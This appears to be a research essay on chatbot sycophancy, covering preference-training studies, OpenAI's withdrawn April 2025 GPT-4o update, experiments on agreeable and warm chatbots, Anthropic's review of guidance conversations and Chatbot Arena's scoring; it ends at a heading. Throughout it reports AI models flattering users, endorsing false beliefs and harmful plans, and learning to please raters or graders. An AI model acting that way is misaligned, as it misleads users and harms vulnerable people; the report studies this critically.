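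The last column is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the same preference holds on every prompt, whereas the gap varies widely between subjects. Agreeing answers may also have won for other reasons, such as a better style, but random grading errors would pull the middle column towards 50% and hide part of a real preference. The two accounts are compatible. Shapira and colleagues explain how training can amplify a small bias, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the bias is small or absent in some datasets and large in others. Neither group trained a chatbot on the human votes and measured what it learned. The Meta team's rubric experiment used prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena but ignored the votes.

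Evidence also suggests that inspecting the votes may not be enough. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers trained it on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The researchers asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before training on the pairs and 32% of the time afterwards.

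The training data contained no obvious cause of the sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred answer in those never gave in to a user who was wrong. Half of the pairs simply treated an answer from Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. Training on that half alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, while training with the labels reversed reduced the rate to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect.

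Shapira and colleagues' theory treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover this kind of transfer, in which a model picks up a general tendency from answers on unrelated subjects. Blank and colleagues used labels from models rather than people, but human raters who prefer more capable chatbots' answers could pass on those chatbots' sycophancy in the same way, even if they never reward agreement with a false claim. Pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 from a pool of 23 models had less than half the effect of the full dataset, which suggests that drawing answers from many models weakens the transfer.

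An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one chatbot on the same pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with three versions of the votes:

| Votes used in training | Raters' reward for false agreement | Raters' reward for warranted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original votes | Kept | Kept |
| Experts decide the pairs in which one answer wrongly agrees | Removed | Kept |
| Experts decide those pairs, and the more agreeable answer wins half of the pairs about valid claims | Removed | Removed |

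If agreement with false claims rises only with the original votes, the likely cause is that raters approved of false agreement. If it also rises when experts decide the disputed pairs, but not when warranted agreement loses its advantage, the chatbot has learned from warranted agreement that agreeing is rewarded in general. A rise with all three versions would suggest that the answers themselves are the cause, as in Blank and colleagues' experiment.

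The researchers would need to repeat the training at several optimisation strengths, because a bias too small to detect under light training may grow as training continues. They should also test the chatbots on both true and false claims, since a chatbot that contradicted everybody would pass a sycophancy test that used only false ones. They could check answers about factual claims against a key, but for moral claims, where Chatbot Arena's voters showed the strongest bias, they would need human judges with no stake in the dispute.

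## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The studies of preference datasets could only estimate how training on such approval affects a chatbot, but here it helped to train one that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI changed several other things in the same update, so the model's behaviour cannot be attributed to the ratings alone.

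OpenAI's fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation published that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

### From candidate to rollback

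OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. For the April update, they trained many versions in slightly different ways and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how much they used the chatbot. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

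Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the paper that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In OpenAI's account, the warning was less clear. The company acknowledges that some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack without recording it as a test result.

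The company had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that OpenAI had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained about unearned flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

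By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full rollback came about five days after the first release.

### How a small change of weight can reverse a result

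OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. Engineers set how much each one counts. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

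The post does not identify the primary signal or give any weights, but invented numbers can illustrate the explanation. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.4 from predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, the total is

total reward = (1 − *w*) × primary reward + *w* × user ratings

The weight starts at 25%, and engineers are considering two changes that would each raise it by three percentage points.

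| Version | Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 25% | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| With either change alone | 28% | 0.688 | 0.684 |
| With both changes | 31% | 0.676 | 0.693 |

When either change is tested alone, the candid answer still scores higher. The order reverses at a weight of about 28.6%, so the flattering answer scores higher only in the combined model. Its lead is small, but Shapira and colleagues' theorem shows that training can amplify a small advantage.

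OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, because users usually give it before they have tried the advice. Someone who opens a soggy cereal café with the model's encouragement will find out months later that the idea was bad, when the rating has already gone into the training data. A thumbs-down can also mislead if the user gives it out of annoyance at a justified correction.

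Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but put more emphasis on the combination of changes in its later post. OpenAI could have measured the effect of the ratings by retraining the model without that reward and comparing the two versions, but neither post mentions such a comparison.

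Memory's role is also uncertain. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The later Meta study's results with user profiles make a broad effect more plausible.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction to avoid it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had revised the document earlier in 2025 to ask for a "firm sounding board" instead of a source of praise. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but that work did not yet affect launches. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

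The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, so a model that told a well-meaning user to act on a bad idea could pass them. OpenAI also tested for false claims and deception, but mostly to track progress.

The A/B test had a more basic weakness, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them, whether it has become more useful or more flattering. Facebook had a similar problem with its "meaningful social interactions" metric. The people who noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update were OpenAI staff who talked to the model and could disagree with users about what a good reply was.

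Averages can also hide serious effects on a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 typical users would include about seven of them. Their symptoms may be unrelated to ChatGPT, but if a new version made all seven much worse, the average rating would barely change.

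OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. These measures address the decision to launch HH more directly than the reward that helped produce it. In its first statement, the company said it would change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings.

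### What public complaints did and did not fix

The speed of the rollback supports the view that public complaints are an effective safeguard. Users noticed within hours a problem that OpenAI's metrics had not shown, and the company acted within days. Users probably noticed so quickly in part because they could compare conversations. Praise that seems sincere in a single chat looks absurd once hundreds of other people have posted the same praise for worse ideas. Users could also test the model deliberately, as the person with the cereal café did.

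After the complaints, OpenAI withdrew only the most obviously sycophantic version and went back to a model from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

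People who enjoy flattery also have little reason to complain about it. In March, a month before HH was released, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. The senders were delighted with the chatbot and would probably have given it a thumbs-up.

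The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters looked for these cases, so the number is not evidence of how common such crises are or whether they would have happened anyway. But the cases show that some users had harmful conversations that the April rollback did not prevent.

By November 2025, OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the release of HH, so the case concerns earlier versions. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations,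 which is not an admission that ChatGPT caused his death.

### Return visits as a measure of success

By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, which had not always paid much attention to how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the *Times* that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, and that this was controversial among staff who cared more about impressive research. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong described the aim as "healthy engagement" and said that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

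Return visits have some advantages over a thumbs-up. They include people who never rate anything, and they happen after users have had time to discover that an answer was wrong.

But HH did well on return visits too. Kleinberg and colleagues' case for trusting return visits assumes that people know what is good for them when they reflect. Someone who mistakes flattery for sound advice may still decide, after careful thought, to come back. Some evidence also suggests that heavy use is a poor sign of benefit. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely people may use it more.

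OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction also depends on how long it will wait before drawing conclusions, because disappointed users can take months to leave.

### A less flattering model and its critics

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI considered this more effective than changing the system prompt, which is easier but has less influence on a model's replies.

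On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a sycophantic reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. The A/B tests used random samples of real replies, so they are better evidence of ordinary behaviour than the fixed test.

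OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a version of GPT-4o that it was still using months after it withdrew HH. The large improvement suggests that much sycophancy remained after the rollback, but the percentages do not show how much. A 75% reduction could be a fall from 4% to 1% or from 40% to 10%. If OpenAI used the same grader in training and in testing, part of the measured improvement may also come from GPT-5 learning forms of sycophancy that the grader does not detect.

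GPT-5 also used people's preferences in a new way, to train the software that decides whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. This software learns partly from which replies users prefer and when they switch models themselves. It also learns from measured correctness, which gives some protection against choosing the more flattering model.

Outside researchers found GPT-5 safer in conversations about mental health, although a Stanford team noted that it could miss harmful patterns that developed over many messages. Some users disliked GPT-5 because they found it colder, and a few said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

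In mid-October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier. Users could now choose a personality, such as candid, quirky or friendly. This lets people have a warm tone without forcing it on everyone, but it would bring back sycophancy if the friendly version didn't correct people when they were wrong.

That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Four employees told the *Times* that his message described the safer chatbot as failing to connect with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal gave staff a reason to prefer versions that people return to, and HH had won on that basis. However, OpenAI could also meet the goal with a more useful product, and by then it had promised to block launches over sycophancy.

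### The Model Spec and the evidence in 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The revision puts more emphasis on using past conversations and memories to work out what people want. This could make answers more relevant, but it also gives the model more information about which opinions a user would like to hear.

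The document is meant to prevent that. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model may adapt its style to a user's preferences and may argue for a particular view on request. Otherwise it should approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because the user seems to want it to. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) connects the rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

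OpenAI also warns against optimising for "immediate approval", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, a user who wants to send an angry email might regret it later. The model can raise that possibility, but should not treat its guess about what the user will later think as the user's decision. This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma of the host with the potato chips, but it is hard to test because graders may disagree about when a warning becomes a lecture.

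Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the new document similar to the old one and criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers. Such examples help little when kindness and candour conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. The 2025 incident is a good reason to take this gap seriously, since the earlier version already discouraged sycophancy when it happened.

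OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a related test of emotional reliance among users under 18, on which GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so its results do not measure how often the problem occurs in normal use. A model that avoids encouraging emotional reliance could still praise a bad essay.

TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users say ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, although the writer's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to settle the question, and complaints come only from people who noticed the flattery.

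In May 2026 Anthropic reported on a larger review of conversations in which people had asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. Conversations about a relationship usually give the chatbot only one person's account, and Chatbot Arena's voters had strongly favoured replies that validated such accounts.

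## Experiments with flattering and warm chatbots

OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update showed that users liked a flattering model, but did not show how the flattery affected them. Researchers have since studied this by randomly assigning people to agreeable or critical chatbots, and by training copies of the same model to be warmer or colder.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice on personal problems, where a chatbot can flatter users by approving of what they have done. They tested 11 models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

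The researchers started with 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. Most of the answers were top-voted Reddit replies, and some came from professional columnists. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer, human or model, endorsed or rejected what the advice-seeker had done or planned to do. Among answers that took a clear position, 39% of the human ones endorsed the advice-seeker, compared with an average of 87% for the models.

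Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed the user's view more often than people did, by 49 percentage points overall. The newsletter article *When the Robot is a Suck-Up* gives this figure correctly, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a model as 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user's view. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and models 87%, a difference of 48 percentage points. Models were therefore more than twice as likely as people to endorse the user on these questions, whereas a 49% increase would have given them a rate of only 58%.

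Most answers took no clear position, however, and including them changes the picture. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives the counts needed to work out each share of all answers:

| | People | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the advice-seeker | 12% | 18% | 19% | 39% |
| Rejected what they did or planned | 19% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Took no clear position | 68% | 77% | 79% | 57% |

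Claude and GPT-4o endorsed users only somewhat more often than people did. The larger difference was that the models seldom told users they were wrong, while people often did.

A second test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on each of these posts said that the poster had behaved badly. The models had to give a one-word verdict, and on average they sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

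The top comment on a Reddit post is an imperfect measure of who was in the wrong, and early votes may have helped it to the top. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with crowdworkers' judgements, so Reddit's voting is unlikely to be the explanation, although both groups probably reflect American norms. A more serious problem is that a model guessing at random would also have sided with the poster about half the time, so the 51% could reflect poor judgement rather than flattery. A fairer test would add posts where the crowd sided with the poster, and check whether models make more mistakes in the poster's favour than against them.

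The researchers also gave the models 6,560 sentences in which Reddit users mentioned doing or planning something potentially harmful, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. The study had no human baseline for these sentences, and a sentence out of context can be hard to judge. But the models differed widely, with endorsement rates ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

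### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from r/AmITheAsshole and read a single reply. In one scenario, a man tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Some participants read a reply saying he was not in the wrong, and others read one saying he was.

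In the third experiment, people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to regard the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and to be polite in both cases. The agreeing version endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models did.

The table gives the effect of agreement compared with criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

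| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair the relationship meant being ready to apologise, do something to improve the situation, or change one's behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. One reason may be that the agreeing chatbot encouraged users to think about the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages in the live chats.

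Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect people. Replies had more influence on participants who considered the adviser objective, and some described the agreeing chatbot as fair or unbiased.

These experiments had no neutral comparison. In the live chats, people whose chatbot agreed with them rated how right they were at about 5.2 on average, compared with about 4.2 for people whose chatbot criticised them. The experiments didn't measure how people who had talked to nobody would rate themselves, so part of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral chatbot hard to design. A group that thought about the conflict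 for the same length of time without a chatbot would have helped.

The live chats also don't show whether agreement made people's judgements less accurate, because nobody established who was right in each conflict. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot would have misled them. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where a crowd had at least judged the person to be in the wrong.

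Participants rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted it about 6–9% more. In the two experiments for which the article gives a percentage, their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. But these differences are modest given that the other chatbot always told people they were wrong. A chatbot that criticised users only when they deserved it might lose few of them. The experiments also did not track whether participants actually came back.

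### Certainty without discovery

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle with a correct answer, because personal conflicts rarely have one. They adapted it from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. A chatbot showed the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two.

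The 557 participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, they saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the next sequence:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
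| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to validate people enthusiastically, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

A chatbot can mislead people in this way without giving a false example. The sequence 8-10-12 does follow the true rule, but the participant never sees a sequence such as 2-8-14 that would rule out the narrower guess.

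Batista and Griffiths show that a chatbot that chooses examples to fit a person's guess would mislead even a perfectly rational person who took the examples for a fair sample. Suppose the true rule is "even numbers", and someone considers it and the narrower rule "even numbers increasing by two" equally likely. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers increases by two. The person guesses the narrower rule, and the chatbot answers with 8-10-12. Such a sequence is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, so the person's probability for that rule rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. If the chatbot had picked even numbers at random, the first example would have disproved the narrower rule nine times out of ten.

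Now take a large group of such people, half of whom guess the narrow rule and end up 91% sure of it after one example. The other half guess the true rule, so the chatbot gives them random even numbers. For nine in ten of them, the example rules out the narrow rule, and the rest also become 91% sure of it. The average probability that the group gives to the narrow rule is 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.91 = 0.5, exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result:

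average of P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = P(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ is the original evidence and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. The result holds if people choose which hypothesis to state in proportion to how likely they think it is. Individuals become more certain, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

The experiment supports the prediction about confidence better than the one about discovery. Discovery did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between participants shown examples that fitted their guesses and those shown examples that contradicted them. In the random group, 16% of participants never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which makes the comparison of confidence between these groups less reliable. The default chatbot may also have treated a guess as a request for matching examples,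 which would be a misunderstanding rather than flattery.

A number puzzle has low stakes, and people may defend their political or moral beliefs differently. But Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also thought more highly of their own intelligence afterward, and rated the sycophantic answers as better.

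### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a chatbot friendlier also makes it more agreeable, which its developer may not intend. They collected real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B.

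The researchers compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

The researchers also changed some questions by adding a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, a wrong answer or both. For example, a user might write that they felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. The original model would correct them, while the warm one might sympathise and agree.

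| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, but sadness increased it. This is worrying because people often turn to a warm chatbot when they are unhappy.

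In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 percentage points. This range is well above the averages in the table, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions. In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots are up to 30% less accurate. This is a different measure, since a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% has lost 30 percentage points but is 37.5% less accurate.

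Any additional training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the damage, not the extra training itself.

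Other checks support the same conclusion. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which did worse on one of them, so they seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably when answering people. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In their 2025 preprint, the researchers also report that simply instructing two of the models to be warm caused similar but smaller and less consistent problems.

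It is less clear which part of warmth was responsible. The researchers' warm style included empathy, informal language and validation of the user. The models may have learned to agree from the validating phrases, so a friendly style without them might do less harm. The researchers also trained the models on rewritten examples rather than people's votes, which shows that a chatbot can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards it for agreeing.

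### Sycophancy in real requests for guidance

Experimenters choose their questions, so their results don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates this. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and, after keeping only unique users, found about 38,000 in which someone asked Claude what to do in their personal life. Another Claude model graded these conversations on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

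Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the requests, so at that rate they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

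Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, which Anthropic attributes partly to users pushing back. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they did not. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. This difference explains little of the higher rate, because if pushback were the only cause, the rate for relationships would be about 11% (0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%). Users' one-sided accounts probably matter more.

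Anthropic's 9% is not comparable with the figures from Cheng and colleagues because Anthropic counted only excessive agreement or praise, while they counted all clear endorsements of what the user had done, including deserved ones. Anthropic also used its own model to grade its own product, and staff checked only a small number of the grades by hand. The grader could miss sycophancy for the same reasons that Claude produced it, especially on spirituality, where people disagree about what a frank answer would be.

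Anthropic used the findings to train its next models. It wrote artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and also improved in other areas. The test was deliberately hard, because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an earlier one had been sycophantic. Anthropic also changed other things between the two models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training.

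### Support, candour and time

Agreement is sometimes the right response. A person who has left a violent partner may need reassurance more than a balanced assessment, and many requests for advice describe sensible plans. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection, that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent how people behave in real relationships, where they also flatter each other. Making chatbots less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use.

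In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. Neutrality is a reasonable standard for someone who asks "Was I wrong?", but less so for someone who only wants comfort. A friend who offers comfort usually knows more about the situation than a chatbot does, and may have to live with the consequences of bad advice.

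A chatbot may be able to comfort people without agreeing with them. In the experiment that varied tone, the chatbot's verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, but a friendly style had no significant effect on either. GPT-4o had rewritten the same verdict in both styles, so the tone of a single reply can change without changing its content. Ibrahim and colleagues show that this is harder to do in training, because models trained to sound warm also became more likely to endorse false beliefs. Developers who make a chatbot friendlier therefore need to test its accuracy again, including with users who are sad or mistaken.

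Hruschka and Appel's *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (2026) provides some evidence that a chatbot can be considerate and still disagree. In two experiments with 1,035 participants, chatbots argued against people's most extreme political views, and those views became less extreme. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the participant's view, paraphrased it and asked questions. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, people who talked to the second version also felt less hostile towards their opponents and more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them. Participants benefited from the conversations without the chatbot agreeing with them, although their less extreme views were not necessarily more accurate.

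Most of the evidence on users comes from single conversations lasting a few minutes. The effects may fade once someone talks to a friend, or to the person they quarrelled with. They may also build up, since researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that long conversations can make a chatbot more likely to agree with a user when it stores details about them. Only 22% of the people in Anthropic's sample mentioned having sought support elsewhere, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, which could show whether they followed the advice and how it turned out.

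## Chatbot Arena: ranking AI models by public vote

On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors compare two answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank AI models. Companies cite the ranking when they launch a model, and some use it to choose between unreleased versions. The votes can therefore become an optimisation target even if nobody trains a model on them.

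### From a vote to a score

A visitor types a question, and the site sends it to two models. The answers appear side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which OpenAI also used for InstructGPT's reward model, except that Arena gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. It uses the same scale as chess ratings. If model A scores *a* and model B scores *b*, then, leaving ties aside,

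P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

For a 100-point lead, this gives 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%.

| Lead in points | Share of decisive votes won |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

A model can therefore lead by 100 points and still lose more than a third of its decisive votes.

The scores are also purely relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher over time. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The ranking held as voters' standards rose, but a high place in it doesn't mean people found the answers acceptable.

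### How the ranking became a yardstick

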